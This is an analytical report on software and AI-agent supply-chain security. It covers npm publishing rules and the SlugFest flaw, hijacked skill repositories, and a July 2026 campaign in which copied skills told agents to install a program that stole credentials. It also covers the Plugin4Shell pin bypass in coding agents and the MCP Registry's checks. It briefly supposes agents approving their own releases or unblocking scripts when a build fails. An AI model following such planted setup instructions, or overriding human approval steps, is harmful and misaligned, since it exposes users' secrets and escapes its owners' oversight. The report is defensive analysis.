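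Software can also supply a second factor, which makes it weaker evidence that a human approved a release. *Package Maintainers Call for Improvements to GitHub's New npm Security Plan* (Gooding, 2025) quotes Samuel Attard, a maintainer of the app framework Electron, whose project used a tool to send one-time codes to its automated builds for more than 50 packages. npm has since blocked new set-ups of such codes in favour of passkeys, which are harder to forward. An agent operating its owner's unlocked computer might still be able to approve its own release if the passkey stored there requires no fingerprint or PIN.

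For an organisation that runs publishing agents, the sensible division is to let the agent build, test and stage releases, and to keep the device that approves them out of its reach. This delays releases, so if one fixes a security hole, users stay exposed until the maintainer is available to approve it.

### The change from options to defaults

The changes already in force came over fourteen months, and several began as options.

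| Date | Change | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 31 July 2025 | Trusted publishing opens to all | Optional |
| October 2025 | New tokens with write access expire after 7 days by default and 90 at most | Compulsory limit |
| 9 December 2025 | npm revokes the remaining "classic" tokens, which were long-lived | Compulsory |
| 22 May 2026 | Staged publishing opens to all | Optional |
| 8 July 2026 | npm 12 blocks installation scripts and dependencies from Git or other web addresses | Default; a project can allow them |
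| 31 July 2026 | Tokens that bypass the second factor can no longer manage accounts or packages | Compulsory |
| 3 September 2026 | Trusted publishing configurations stage by default | Default; direct publishing is a separate choice |
| 18 September 2026 | Stage-only tokens | Optional |
| 2 October 2026 | Unused trusted publishing configurations expire after 48 hours | Compulsory |
| January 2027 | Tokens that bypass the second factor can no longer publish directly | Planned |

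#### Installation

npm 12 changes what happens on the user's machine. It no longer runs a dependency's installation scripts unless the project has allowed them, which blocks the route that Shai-Hulud used. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) confirmed that this and the two other restrictions were on by default.

npm also restricts Git dependencies, which it fetches straight from a code repository. Such a dependency can include a settings file that replaces the Git program with one the attacker chose, so it could run code even on a machine where the user had turned scripts off. In February, npm introduced a setting to block Git dependencies, and GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) encouraged people to use it. The setting blocked nothing by default until July, when npm changed the default to block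 Git dependencies.

The npm program enforces these rules, not the registry, so anyone who stays on npm 11 without changing the settings keeps the old behaviour. The new defaults also don't make a malicious package safe, because its ordinary code still runs when a project uses it. The exception procedure suits people better than agents. A developer lists the blocked scripts, approves the trusted ones with a command, and saves the result in a project file. A coding agent that can run commands and edit that file could approve a script just because the build failed without it.

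#### Tokens

Some npm tokens bypass the second factor because an unattended build can't respond to a two-factor prompt. Before 31 July 2026, a thief could use one to create new tokens or add a maintainer, and so keep access after the owner revoked the stolen token. GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) ended that. As of early December, however, these tokens can still publish directly, so a worm that steals one can still spread by publishing packages, as Shai-Hulud did.

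npm plans to close this gap in January 2027, when these tokens will be able only to read private packages and stage new versions. Publishers can already switch to stage-only tokens, which GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) offers to projects that can't yet use trusted publishing. A stolen stage-only token is still dangerous, because it can move the label that tells npm which version is the latest. A thief could point the label back to an old version with a known security hole, and no one would have to approve a new release.

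### Whether defaults change behaviour

The best comparison of optional and compulsory rules is Schorlemmer and colleagues' 2024 study, which found signing nearly universal on Maven Central, where it was required, and declining on PyPI, where it was not. The study is now dated, since it predates npm's trusted publishing, and it did not include npm.

The same study found that starting to sign is the hardest part, and that maintainers who start tend to continue. This favours making signing a default rather than a recommendation, because a default gets maintainers through the set-up once, and they may then keep signing largely out of habit.

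Newer figures show the same pattern. In Santos-Grueiro's 2026 sample, 43% of npm packages had at least one release with provenance, several years after it became available as an option. Trusted publishing attaches provenance automatically, so at most roughly 43% of those packages had ever used it. The share among all npm packages is probably lower, because the sample overrepresented packages with frequent releases.

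GitHub's *npm trusted publishing now supports CircleCI* (2026) makes a more favourable claim, that trusted publishing covers "a large majority of npm publishers by CI provider". This counts publishers whose build service is compatible, whether or not they have switched.

By contrast, npm revoked all remaining classic tokens on a single day. It didn't have to persuade anyone, but unprepared maintainers had no way to carry on as before.

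So far npm has been more willing to impose its moderate protections than its strongest ones. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) reported in August that staged and trusted publishing were still optional and "unevenly adopted". The September change made staging the default only for publishers who use trusted publishing. The January deadline will go further, because automated projects will have to choose between trusted publishing and human approval.

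These credential rules do not stop an attacker who publishes malware from their own account. Someone who registers an invented package name can create a passkey, approve the release and comply with every rule. npm relies mainly on its malware scan against such attackers, and since July the scan has run before a new version becomes available.

### SlugFest: trust in a name that changed hands

When a registry recommends a protection to everyone, a mistake in that protection can spread just as widely. In June 2026, Bloom Security reported such a mistake, which it named SlugFest, in trusted publishing. The name comes from "slug", GitHub's word for a repository's address in the form owner/name.

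When a maintainer set up trusted publishing, npm recorded the repository's slug. GitHub also gives each repository and owner a permanent number that doesn't change after a rename, and includes both numbers in the identity statement it sends to npm. npm ignored these numbers until the repository had published the package for the first time (The Hacker News, *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking*, 2026).

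Suppose a developer connects a package to the repository ana/weather but never publishes from it, and later renames the account to ana-labs. The name ana/weather is now available. An attacker registers it, adds a workflow file with the expected filename, and runs it. GitHub correctly confirms that the workflow belongs to ana/weather, and npm lets it publish the developer's package, even though the attacker hasn't stolen a password or token.

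*npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) gives the fullest account of the evidence. Bloom carried out the whole attack on its own package and repositories. It counted more than 1,500 exposed packages. Together they had over a million downloads a month, an average of several hundred each. GitHub permanently retires some popular repository names when their owner's account disappears, but Bloom says it counted only packages whose old repository name was available.

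Bloom doesn't know whether anyone used the flaw in a real attack. Adebayo reports that it blocked a customer's AI agent from installing one of the exposed packages. That shows agents try to install such packages, but not that this one contained anything harmful.

The malicious release would also have carried valid provenance naming the attacker's repository. Because that repository would have had the same name as the developer's old one, a person or program that compared only names would not have noticed the change of owner. Checking the permanent number would have revealed it.

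#### GitHub's remedy

GitHub confirmed the report on 9 June, three days after Bloom sent it, and announced a fix on 2 October. Bloom told Zorz that it received its last reply on 8 July and that six later messages went unanswered.

A new configuration now expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer publishes with it. The first successful release ties the configuration to the repository's permanent identity and removes the expiry. An attacker can therefore exploit an abandoned repository name for at most two days, instead of indefinitely.

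GitHub's statement does not make clear whether npm also tied older configurations to a permanent identity if they had already been used to publish. Bloom's description suggests that these configurations were safe anyway, because the flaw required a repository that had never released the package.

The two-day limit slightly inconveniences honest maintainers. Someone who releases a package once a year now has to set up trusted publishing within two days of a release, and someone who configures 80 packages at once has to publish all 80 in that time or set some of them up again. npm could have avoided this by recording the permanent number at the start, at least for public GitHub repositories. *Trusted publishing for GitHub Actions* (Arderne, 2026) reports that the deployment service Trigger.dev lets its users do so through an optional setting.

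### Maintainers' objections and npm's replies

Most of the maintainers who commented on npm's plans in September 2025 supported tighter security. Attard welcomed the end of classic tokens even though Electron would have to move its 50-odd packages. The maintainers' complaints were about how much work npm was giving volunteers and whether the replacements were ready.

#### Extra work

*npm to Implement Staged Publishing After Turbulent Shift Off Classic Tokens* (Gooding, 2026) reports that Adam Jones called the move especially hard for teams with many packages. Maintainers had to configure trusted publishing on npm's website one package at a time. Those who kept using tokens had to replace them regularly, often in each repository separately. Another developer, Eric Cornelissen, had warned that short expiry dates would lead people to create tokens with broader permissions than they needed,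 to avoid making several.

npm answered the first complaint in February 2026 with a command that configures many packages at once. This came two months after it had revoked the classic tokens, so the maintainers with the most packages did the most work by hand. Batch approval in staged publishing meets a similar need, since one project may release dozens of packages together, but it also makes careless approval easier.

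Jordan Harband, another maintainer, questioned whether shorter token lifetimes would have prevented any real incident, because thieves usually use tokens soon after stealing them. That criticism is fair for worms such as Shai-Hulud, which could use a fresh token within minutes, but a seven-day limit does help with a token that someone left in an old file.

#### Broken builds

The revocation in December 2025 broke publishing for many projects. The command-line tools for managing the new tokens arrived the same day, and maintainers reported unclear errors and failed logins. Some had to log in again every two hours just to install private packages. Within days, npm extended sessions to twelve hours.

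npm 12 had a better introduction. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) appeared a month before the release and pointed developers to a version that displayed warnings without blocking anything. They could list the affected scripts and approve the necessary ones in advance. Projects that didn't do this could still fail to build, especially if a package has to compile code for the user's machine. A month is short for a volunteer, but nobody has to upgrade on the day of release, whereas the revoked tokens stopped working for everyone.

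#### Dependence on a few build services

At first, trusted publishing worked only with GitHub Actions and GitLab. Maintainers warned that organisations that run their own build servers, or use services such as Jenkins and Buildkite, would have no workable replacement for their tokens. npm added support for CircleCI in April 2026. GitHub owns npm and GitHub Actions, one of the three supported services, so it also stands to gain customers from the rule.

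Stage-only tokens are a partial answer, because any build system can use one. But if npm keeps to its timetable, from January 2027 only projects on build services it has approved, such as GitHub Actions, will be able to publish fully automatically. Projects on other services will need a person to approve every release. This restricts openness more than the extra set-up does, and npm could reduce the problem by accepting identity statements from more services before the deadline.

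#### Missing checks

Wes Todd, a maintainer involved in security work at the OpenJS Foundation, objected that trusted publishing had no second-factor step for automated builds. The foundation's guidance did not recommend trusted publishing for critical projects. Staged publishing added a second-factor step in May 2026.

Attard wanted any package that had once used trusted publishing to be required to keep using it permanently. Otherwise, a thief with access to the maintainer's npm account could switch it off and publish in a less secure way. npm has adopted part of this idea by requiring a second factor to change the settings, which stops a thief who has only a token. A thief who has taken over the whole account, including the second factor, can still change the settings back.

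#### Delays or signatures

npm now makes some accounts read-only for 72 hours after their owner changes the email address or uses a recovery code. The delay gives the real owner time to notice a takeover. InfoQ describes a dispute on the forum Hacker News about whether such delays work. One commenter had bought the expired email domain of a package's only author for eight dollars, which was enough to request a password reset. In that case the author no longer received the warnings, so a wait of 72 hours, or of a month, might have made no difference.

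The same commenter wanted authors to sign packages with their own keys, as Linux distributions do. According to InfoQ, npm has declined this for a decade because it would deter contributors. Author signatures would have stopped the buyer of the expired domain, who had the author's email address but not the key. They would be less useful against a worm that finds the key on the author's laptop. Another participant argued that Linux distributions are safer mainly because fewer people can release updates and each update waits before it reaches users.

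Maven's record gives some support to npm's caution. Maven requires authors to sign their packages, yet almost a third of the Maven signatures in Schorlemmer and colleagues' study were unsound. npm could offer optional author signing without excluding anyone. Clients could then warn users when a package that had always carried its author's signature arrived without one.

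## Approved plugins that were replaced afterwards

npm stores the packages it lists, but many marketplaces for skills and plugins only point to files on GitHub. A company can therefore approve a plugin on such a marketplace and later run different code under the same approval. This happens if someone else takes over the repository, if the publisher changes the files, or if the agent doesn't check what it has downloaded.

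### Old account names that anyone can claim

Some skill marketplaces identify a repository by a name that someone else can claim after the owner renames their account. The same weakness is behind SlugFest, the flaw in npm's trusted publishing. At first, GitHub redirects the old address to the new one. But if someone else recreates the repository under the old name, which GitHub prevents only for popular projects, the marketplace's unchanged listing sends agents to that person's files.

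*Context Matters* tested for this problem on skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, whose installation tools both download skills from GitHub. To check whether GitHub would allow a takeover, the researchers registered the abandoned account names and started to create repositories under the old names. They stopped before the last step so that forwarding would keep working for current users. They found seven vulnerable repositories that supplied 121 skills, and they kept the account names so that nobody else could claim them. Most of these skills were little used. On skills.sh, the median vulnerable skill had 25 downloads and the most popular had 2,032.

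AIR, the firm behind the test skill that passed every scanner, later gave much higher numbers. Its September 2026 report, *Plugin4Shell*, mentions an earlier investigation into 925 hijacked skills that affected 134,000 agents. The brief summary doesn't give the number of repositories or AIR's criteria for counting an agent as affected, so only part of the gap can be explained.

One likely reason is that the Austrian team had to register each account by hand and therefore tested only repositories with at least five stars. In the study's sample of repositories with flagged skills, 43% had no stars, so the threshold probably excluded many candidates. A few more repositories would also raise the total quickly, because the seven vulnerable ones held about 17 skills each. At that rate, 54 repositories would account for all of AIR's 925 skills. The user figures are easier to reconcile, since AIR's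 average of 145 agents per skill is compatible with a median of 25 downloads if a few skills are much more popular than the rest.

The original author may not know that renaming an account puts anyone at risk. skills.sh lists a skill after someone installs it with the site's command-line tool while usage reporting is on, so authors never submit their skills and have no reason to warn the site about a rename. The marketplaces also don't reliably detect changes. When the Austrian team tried to download the listed skills, 21,800 were no longer in the repositories that the listings pointed to.

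A marketplace could prevent these takeovers by storing the permanent number GitHub gives each repository and hiding the listing if the number behind the address changes. An honest publisher who deletes and recreates a repository would only have to list it again. The researchers recommended that marketplaces distribute the skills themselves, as ClawHub does. Old addresses then no longer matter, but the marketplace has to store every skill and remove harmful copies. Neither measure stops someone who has stolen the current owner's account.

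### Skills that turned malicious after release

A publisher can also change a skill after it has become popular. *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, a report from the security company Zenity's research lab, describes a campaign that did this on skills.sh in July 2026. On 2 July, an account called karli-paperclip copied the entire repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a new GitHub organisation named getpaperclipai (the real one is paperclipai). The copy included the skills that come with Paperclip.

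skills.sh recorded the first installs of the copied skills on 5 July, when their files were still identical to the originals. Anyone who reviewed the files that day would have found nothing wrong with them, although the publisher was already an impostor. On 11 July, the attacker added a setup guide in seven places. The guide told agents to install Paperclip only from the attacker's repository, and included a command that downloaded and ran a program from the attacker's server. On a Mac or Linux machine, the program searched 127 locations for passwords, keys and other secrets and sent what it found to the attacker.

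The main skill files still described ordinary tasks. An agent opened the setup guide only when it needed to install or start Paperclip, and some skills led to it through another skill. A reviewer who read only the main file would therefore have missed the command.

Internet Archive snapshots confirm that the skills repeatedly appeared on the site's trending list. By 2 August the family had more than 1.7 million installs. That number greatly overstates the harm, because it includes repeated installs by the same user and counts separately the skills that people often installed together. It also includes installs from before 11 July, and many later users may never have asked their agent to set up Paperclip. Zenity says it doesn't know how many people the attack affected.

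Researchers spotted one of the same attacker's malicious packages on PyPI in under two hours and another within an hour, while the skills stayed malicious for 22 days. Zenity doesn't explain the difference, but PyPI treats every release as a new file, which outside researchers can inspect when it arrives. On skills.sh, the malicious guide appeared behind existing listings.

The second PyPI package also showed that a clean source repository doesn't prove the published package is safe. Its public code looked harmless, but the automated build downloaded a file that the attacker had uploaded by hand and published that instead. To notice this, a reviewer would have had to read the build instructions or compare the finished package with the source.

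Zenity also found dozens of other skills with malicious or dangerous behaviour, and hundreds of empty package names that attackers seemed to be holding for later, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* notes that Zenity sells security for agents and promotes its own scanning tool alongside the findings. But Zenity's report includes dates, commit identifiers and domain names that others can check.

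Pinning is the rule that addresses this attack. A company that had pinned the skills to the 5 July version would have kept harmless files, and the 11 July change would have needed a new review. But pinning would not have helped someone who first installed the Paperclip skills on 12 July, because it would have locked in the malicious version. Checking whether getpaperclipai was really the publisher of Paperclip would have been useful to that person.

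### The check that four agents left out

Pinning a plugin to a version protects users only if the agent checks that it received that version. In September 2026, AIR researchers Or Nevo, Dor Granat and Niv Hoffman reported that the four leading coding agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI) did not check this. They named the flaw Plugin4Shell.

These agents fetch plugins with Git, the program that most developers use to track changes to code. Git saves each state of a project as a commit and gives it a 40-character identifier computed from its content. A marketplace pins a plugin by recording the identifier of the reviewed commit. A Git branch is a named label that the repository's owner can move from one commit to another.

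*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes how an attacker can replace a plugin's code after it has been reviewed. Git allows a branch to have almost any name, including one identical to a commit identifier. If a branch and a commit share a name, Git uses the branch. An attacker who controls a plugin's repository can therefore create a branch named after the reviewed commit, point it at malicious code and make it the repository's default. When the agent requests the reviewed commit, it receives the malicious code and reports that it has installed the right version.

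The mistake is to accept a download because its label matches the pin, without checking the contents. In Git, the agent should check which commit the downloaded files actually belong to and stop if it isn't the pinned one. This works because Git computes a commit's identifier from its content, so an attacker can't choose it the way they can choose a branch's name. Constantin describes the fix as a single line of code.

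Gemini CLI had a slightly different version of the flaw. It downloaded the correct commit, then told Git to open FETCH_HEAD, Git's temporary name for whatever it has just fetched. If the attacker had named the default branch FETCH_HEAD, Git opened that branch instead. The same comparison would have caught this.

The attacker needs control of the plugin's repository. Someone who has claimed an old account name or stolen a maintainer's password has that control, as does a maintainer who turns dishonest. A pin would ordinarily protect users from all three.

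AIR's claim that the flaw left millions of agents vulnerable reflects how widely people use the four products, not how many attacks took place. AIR notes that a marketplace could block the main version of the attack by accepting only plugins hosted on services that reject branch names shaped like commit identifiers, which in practice means GitHub. The main version therefore shouldn't work on plugins hosted on GitHub, where most skills are, so the real exposure was probably smaller. AIR also calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability of the agent ecosystem, but AIR and the Austrian team had already described takeovers that seem to contradict this.

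### How the vendors responded

AIR found the flaw in May and told all four vendors in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' pages on 27 September.

| Agent | Fix | Public information from the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Version 2.1.179, released on 16 June | The release notes don't mention the fix |
| Codex | Version 0.146.0, which AIR verified on 12 August | The list of changes includes a check on pinned plugins |
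| GitHub Copilot | None found | The documentation promises that moving a branch can't affect a pinned plugin |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google is retiring the product for most users |

Copilot's position is the most troubling, because a company that relies on GitHub's documentation would think it was protected, which AIR's work contradicts. Google's decision is easier to defend for users who have already moved from Gemini CLI to its replacement, Antigravity CLI. Anyone who stays on Gemini CLI has to avoid third-party plugins or check them some other way.

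By 18 September, none of the vendors had published a security advisory, and the flaw had no CVE number, the public identifier that security software uses to recognise a known flaw. A company scanning its computers for known flaws would therefore have got no warning about an old copy of Claude Code.

### Why a marketplace cannot guarantee the pin

The marketplace supplies the commit identifier, but the agent downloads the plugin. If the agent doesn't check the download against the identifier, even a marketplace that reviews every plugin thoroughly can't tell that the user has received something other than what it reviewed. The marketplace could limit plugins to GitHub, but this would exclude developers on other services that the agents officially support, and it wouldn't fix Gemini CLI's version of the flaw.

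Each rule covers a different part of the route from the publisher to the user's machine.

| Rule | Someone claims an old account name | The publisher adds malware later | A branch imitates the pinned commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The marketplace stores the repository's permanent number | Stops it | No effect | Helps only if the attacker claimed an old name |
| The marketplace distributes its own copy | Stops it | Helps until the marketplace accepts the new version | Stops it if the agent installs that copy |
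| The agent requests a pinned commit | Stops it unless the attacker also imitates the commit | Keeps the reviewed version | Fails |
| The agent also checks which commit it received | Stops it | Keeps the reviewed version | Stops it |

The last rule barely reduces openness. Publishers don't have to prove their identity or wait for approval, and new developers can use any hosting service. There is little reason to make the check optional, since the agent's maker writes it once and every user benefits.

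A common plugin format makes it more important that agents check pins. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) introduced a standard for packaging skills and MCP servers, so that developers can build a plugin once and run it in many agents. GitHub published the standard in August with companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud division, and Google joined as a maintainer. The same package can now reach both agents that check pins and agents that don't, and neither the publisher nor the marketplace controls which kind a user has.

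The standard's maintainers could address this with a shared test that requires every compatible agent to refuse a harmless plugin with a misleading branch name. AIR found the same mistake in four products from four companies, so the next agent's developers may make it too.

Company policies can also make the missing check more serious. In November, GitHub gave administrators a setting that allows skills, MCP servers and other additions to Copilot only through plugins, according to KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming*. The setting is a sensible way to enforce an approved list, but every approved component then arrives by the route that Plugin4Shell attacked, so the restriction is only as reliable as Copilot's handling of pins.

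### Updates that nobody approves

AIR describes Plugin4Shell as an attack that needs no click from the victim. *Plugin4Shell* (Sakis, 2026) adds that automatic updates must be on. Suppose a company uses an approved plugin that formats invoices. Its maintainer submits a harmless update, and the marketplace reviews it and records the new commit. The maintainer then creates a branch with the same name as that commit and puts malicious code in it. Agents that update automatically could install this code overnight, while an employee who updates by hand would have to start the update.

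That employee probably wouldn't notice anything, because the agent would display the reviewed commit's identifier. Manual updating mostly adds a delay, which helps if someone else discovers the attack first. With the Paperclip skills, discovery took 22 days, longer than most people would want to postpone every update.

Automatic updates can still include human review. If the marketplace changes a pin only after a review, and the agent checks that the plugin it receives matches the pin, a person has approved each version before users receive it. One reviewer can do this for thousands of users, and will usually do it better than an employee who clicks "update" to get rid of a notification. Automatic updates are dangerous when the plugin is unpinned or the agent doesn't check the pin, because code that nobody has reviewed can then run.

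### When a fix has to spread quickly

Pinning a plugin to an approved version delays good updates as well as malicious ones. If a company takes ten days to review a new version, it remains exposed during that time to any security hole the new version closes. The delay can be especially dangerous because attackers can compare the old and new code to find the hole.

Some vendors make this harder by fixing flaws without telling anyone. *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (Poireault, 2026) reported in October that the makers of OpenCode, another coding agent, had silently fixed a flaw that could let attackers run their own code on a user's machine. Researchers at Pillar Security warned that people on older versions didn't know they were at risk. Claude Code's users were in a similar position for 93 days, from the release of the fix in June until AIR's report. Someone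 who had pinned the previous version and read the release notes would have found no security reason to upgrade.

One reason to stay quiet was that Anthropic had a fix in June, before Codex did, and a detailed announcement could have helped attackers target the other three agents. But the secrecy was only partial, because Codex's public list of changes described the new check. AIR had verified that release 36 days before it published its report. A skilled attacker who read the entry could have guessed the flaw and tried it on Copilot, while ordinary users were the least likely to work it out.

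Silent fixes also undermine the security exception to a minimum-age rule, because without a public warning a client can't tell an urgent fix from a routine release. A vendor could keep the details private but still mark the release as a security update, then explain the flaw later. This would alert attackers that a flaw exists, but it would also give careful users a reason to update quickly.

Reviewers can work faster when they have already approved an earlier version, because they need to read only what changed. A one-line fix like the one for Plugin4Shell would take minutes to review. If a supposed emergency fix rewrites forty files, a longer wait is reasonable. This approach favours publishers who release small, separate fixes, which volunteers can do as easily as large companies.

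It also makes sense to let the agent update itself quickly while holding plugins to reviewed versions. A company that uses Claude Code already trusts Anthropic with the computers it runs on, and no plugin update could have fixed Plugin4Shell. The delay then applies only to plugins, which come from many unfamiliar publishers. A faulty or compromised release of the agent could still reach everyone at once, but the company can reduce that risk by trying each release on a few machines for a day.

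Before loading a pinned plugin, an agent should check both that the files match the pin and that the marketplace hasn't revoked that version. GitHub and Vercel, which runs skills.sh, removed the malicious skills, listings and repositories within 12 hours of Zenity's report, but people who had already installed the skills had to delete them by hand. A client that had pinned the 11 July version would have kept accepting it because the files matched the pin.

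## The official MCP Registry: verified names and few other checks

Like many skill marketplaces, the official MCP Registry points to code that it doesn't store. Its only strictly enforced rule is that publishers must prove they control the name they publish under. It leaves most other checks to package hosts, marketplaces and client applications.

The registry opened as a preview in September 2025, and its documentation still called it a preview in late November 2026. During the preview, the maintainers may reset the data or make changes that break other software. The Model Context Protocol's April 2026 charter for the working group that runs the registry sets no date for a final release.

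Kraishan downloaded the whole registry in August 2026 and counted 21,643 servers with 72,606 published versions (*Same Name, Different Server*, 2026). StackOne's figure for the same month was about 2,000 higher. Many MCP servers are not in the registry. Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues searched directories, package hosts and public code in June and found 78,302 projects that looked like MCP servers (*MCP-Eco*, 2026). They haven't measured how many of these are MCP servers, but even if only half were, the official registry would be missing a large share.

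### Who does what

For the weather server, npm scans the code for malware. A marketplace then decides whether to list the server, and may add ratings or its own security review. The user's application searches that marketplace.

According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, makers of these applications should use a marketplace instead of reading the official registry directly. The working group's charter rules out ranking servers or choosing between them. Companies can run private registries in the same format. They can also restrict GitHub Copilot to the servers in a registry they choose, according to *Model Context Protocol Registry*, a set of personal notes.

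This division of labour has a gap, because a publisher whose server runs only on their own computers can list its web address without a package. In Kraishan's data, 27% of the version records had no package, so npm and PyPI had nothing to scan for those. A marketplace is the first service that might check such a server, but it can only test the server from outside unless the operator shares the code.

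### Proving control of a GitHub name

A developer with the GitHub account "alice" runs the registry's publishing tool and chooses to log in through GitHub. The tool displays a link and a short code. Alice opens the link, enters the code and approves the login. The registry then gets her account name from GitHub, and she can publish under names such as io.github.alice/weather-server. This is free and doesn't require a website.

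Before the owner-only rule, any member of an organisation could publish or overwrite servers under its name. According to Model Context Protocol's guide to authentication, the ordinary login currently doesn't work even for owners, because the GitHub access it provides doesn't show which organisations a person belongs to. An owner has to supply a GitHub token that can read their role, or publish from an automated build on GitHub Actions.

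The automated route works much like npm's trusted publishing, and nobody has to approve each release. One server in Kraishan's census had published 1,159 versions in less than a year, probably through automation.

### Proving control of a domain

The owner of example.com creates a pair of linked keys, keeps the private key secret, and puts the public key in the domain's DNS record. To log in, the publishing tool signs the current time with the private key, and the registry checks the signature against the public key. The owner can then publish under com.example/, the domain with its parts in reverse order. This order puts the verified part at the start of the name, where a program can easily check it.

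Someone who can't edit the DNS record can put the public key in a file at a fixed address on the website instead. The registry fetches this file itself, so a firewall that blocks automated visitors can make the login fail.

The registry tries every valid key in the DNS record. A publisher who adds a new key after a theft also has to delete the stolen one, or the thief can keep publishing.

According to StackOne, a remote server listed under a domain name such as com.example must also have an address on example.com or one of its subdomains. StackOne describes this limit only for domain names, so a server listed under a GitHub name such as io.github.alice can apparently have any address.

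### Connecting the package to the name

A package must contain its registry name, so Alice cannot list Acme's npm package under her own name. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types* gives a different verification method for each kind of package.

| Where the code is | What links the package to the registry name |
|---|---|
| npm | A field in the package's settings file |
| PyPI, or NuGet for Microsoft's .NET | A line in the package's description, which can be inside a hidden comment |
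| Docker Hub and other container registries | A label on the container image |
| GitHub or GitLab, as an MCPB file (a whole server in one file) | Nothing; the file's address only has to contain "mcp" |

For the first three kinds, only someone who can publish the package can add the name, so a match shows that the package's owner controls the entry or at least agreed to the listing. The check doesn't stop Alice from copying Acme's code into a new package and listing that as her own.

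The rule for MCPB files is weaker than the registry's stated standard. Glama's *Official MCP Registry Server.json Requirements*, a copy of the official rules, requires every package to include proof of its owner, but the documented check for MCPB files doesn't require any. The manifest must contain a digest of the file, but the registry relies on the client to compare it with the download. Relying on clients is risky because four leading coding agents failed to make a similar check on plugins.

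NVD's *CVE-2026-45781 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, reports that the registry skipped the ownership check on a container image when the image's host was refusing requests after receiving too many. This let publishers list images they didn't control, until version 1.7.9 of the registry's software fixed the flaw.

### What the maintainers remove

Under Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Moderation Policy*, the maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that don't work at all. Spam includes the same server submitted under several names. Illegal content includes copyright violations and hacking tools.

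The maintainers tolerate servers that have bugs, security holes, or adult content, or that do the same thing as other servers. An honest publisher can therefore leave a server open to anyone on the internet and keep the listing. In the policy, the maintainers tell consumers to "assume minimal-to-no moderation" and warn that the registry may contain entries that break the rules but haven't been removed yet.

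A user who finds a malicious server should report it to the package host and open an issue on the registry's GitHub page. A deleted entry's record usually stays readable, but the maintainers can erase it in extreme cases, such as when its text is illegal. A publisher who disagrees with a removal also has to open a GitHub issue, and the policy sets no deadline for a reply.

Publishers appear to have gained some power to withdraw their own entries. The registry's FAQ still says they can't delete a server, but a copy of its code on GitCode includes a February 2026 change that lets them mark a version as deprecated or deleted and add a message directing users to a replacement.

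### Flaws in the listed servers

Kraishan obtained source code for 14,353 of the registry's servers and used a scanner to search it for 31 patterns associated with security problems. The scanner reported at least one serious problem in 11.1% of the servers. Kraishan then checked 294 findings of all kinds by hand and judged only 56% to be correct. Correcting for the error rate of each type of finding lowered the estimate for serious problems to about 7.6%, or roughly 1,090 servers.

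The most common serious problem was that servers accepted connections without proper access controls, which about 6.8% did after the correction. The moderation policy allows such flaws, so enforcing it better would not remove these servers.

The estimate relies on hand-checking by one person and leaves out a third of the registry's servers, mostly because Kraishan couldn't find their code. Any problems the scanner missed would make the true figure higher.

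The study provides much less evidence about malicious servers. The scanner found no obvious hidden instructions for the model in tool descriptions. It would have missed disguised instructions, and it didn't look for servers that do their job while secretly copying the user's data. There appears to be no count of malicious servers in the official registry.

Kraishan also compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had more than one. Of these, 370 (4.2%) had moved their service to a different host while keeping the same name. Most of the moves were probably routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. Moves under GitHub names deserve more suspicion, because a server named after a domain has to stay on that domain. Kraishan doesn't report how many of the 370 had GitHub names.

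Clients could ask for the user's approval again when a server's host changes, as Kraishan recommends. The census found 441 such changes in 37,160 updates, or about 1.2%, so the question would be rare enough that users might still read it.

Changes to a server's tools are harder to catch because the registry doesn't record which tools a server offers. If the weather server adds a tool that reads the user's files, the server's description and address can stay the same. Kraishan wants the registry to record each version's tools so that clients can show what has changed. This would add little work for publishers, since a server already has to describe its tools to the agents that use it. An operator could still change what a tool does without changing the tool's description.

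### The case for leaving quality to others

The maintainers' reasons for limiting checks are partly practical. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Design Principles* favours low running costs and advises against "features that require constant human intervention or moderation". The charter lists only four active members, from four small companies. At ten minutes each, reviewing all 21,643 servers once would take about 3,600 hours, and many servers would have new versions before the reviews were finished.

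The maintainers also didn't want to displace the catalogues that companies and volunteers had already built. In their launch announcement, they argued that users have different needs and that marketplaces can meet those needs better. A hospital might accept only servers from suppliers it has a contract with, while a hobbyist might want to try newly published ones. A single quality standard would not suit both.

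The strongest argument for this arrangement is that it limits the damage from a wrong decision. If a marketplace unfairly rejects a new developer's server, the developer can still list it elsewhere, whereas a rejection by the official registry could keep it out of every marketplace that relies on the registry. Such mistakes would be common with automatic checks like Kraishan's scanner, which flagged 1,599 servers for serious problems when about 500 of them probably had none.

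There are also many curators to choose from. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) identified 17 marketplaces. A registry in the same format runs on a web domain of the City and County of San Francisco.

### When nobody does the checking

All of this depends on someone downstream checking the servers, and the registry can't make anyone do it. Its data is public, so an application can skip the marketplaces and read the full list. The documentation advises against this, but the launch announcement invited makers of client software to use the data.

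Marketplaces may not check much either. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found more than 20,000 servers on one catalogue, MCP Store, probably too many for it to have reviewed each one carefully. Kraishan cites an earlier study of six marketplaces in which more than half of the listed projects were invalid or of little value. Some catalogues copied fake projects from the FakeGit campaign.

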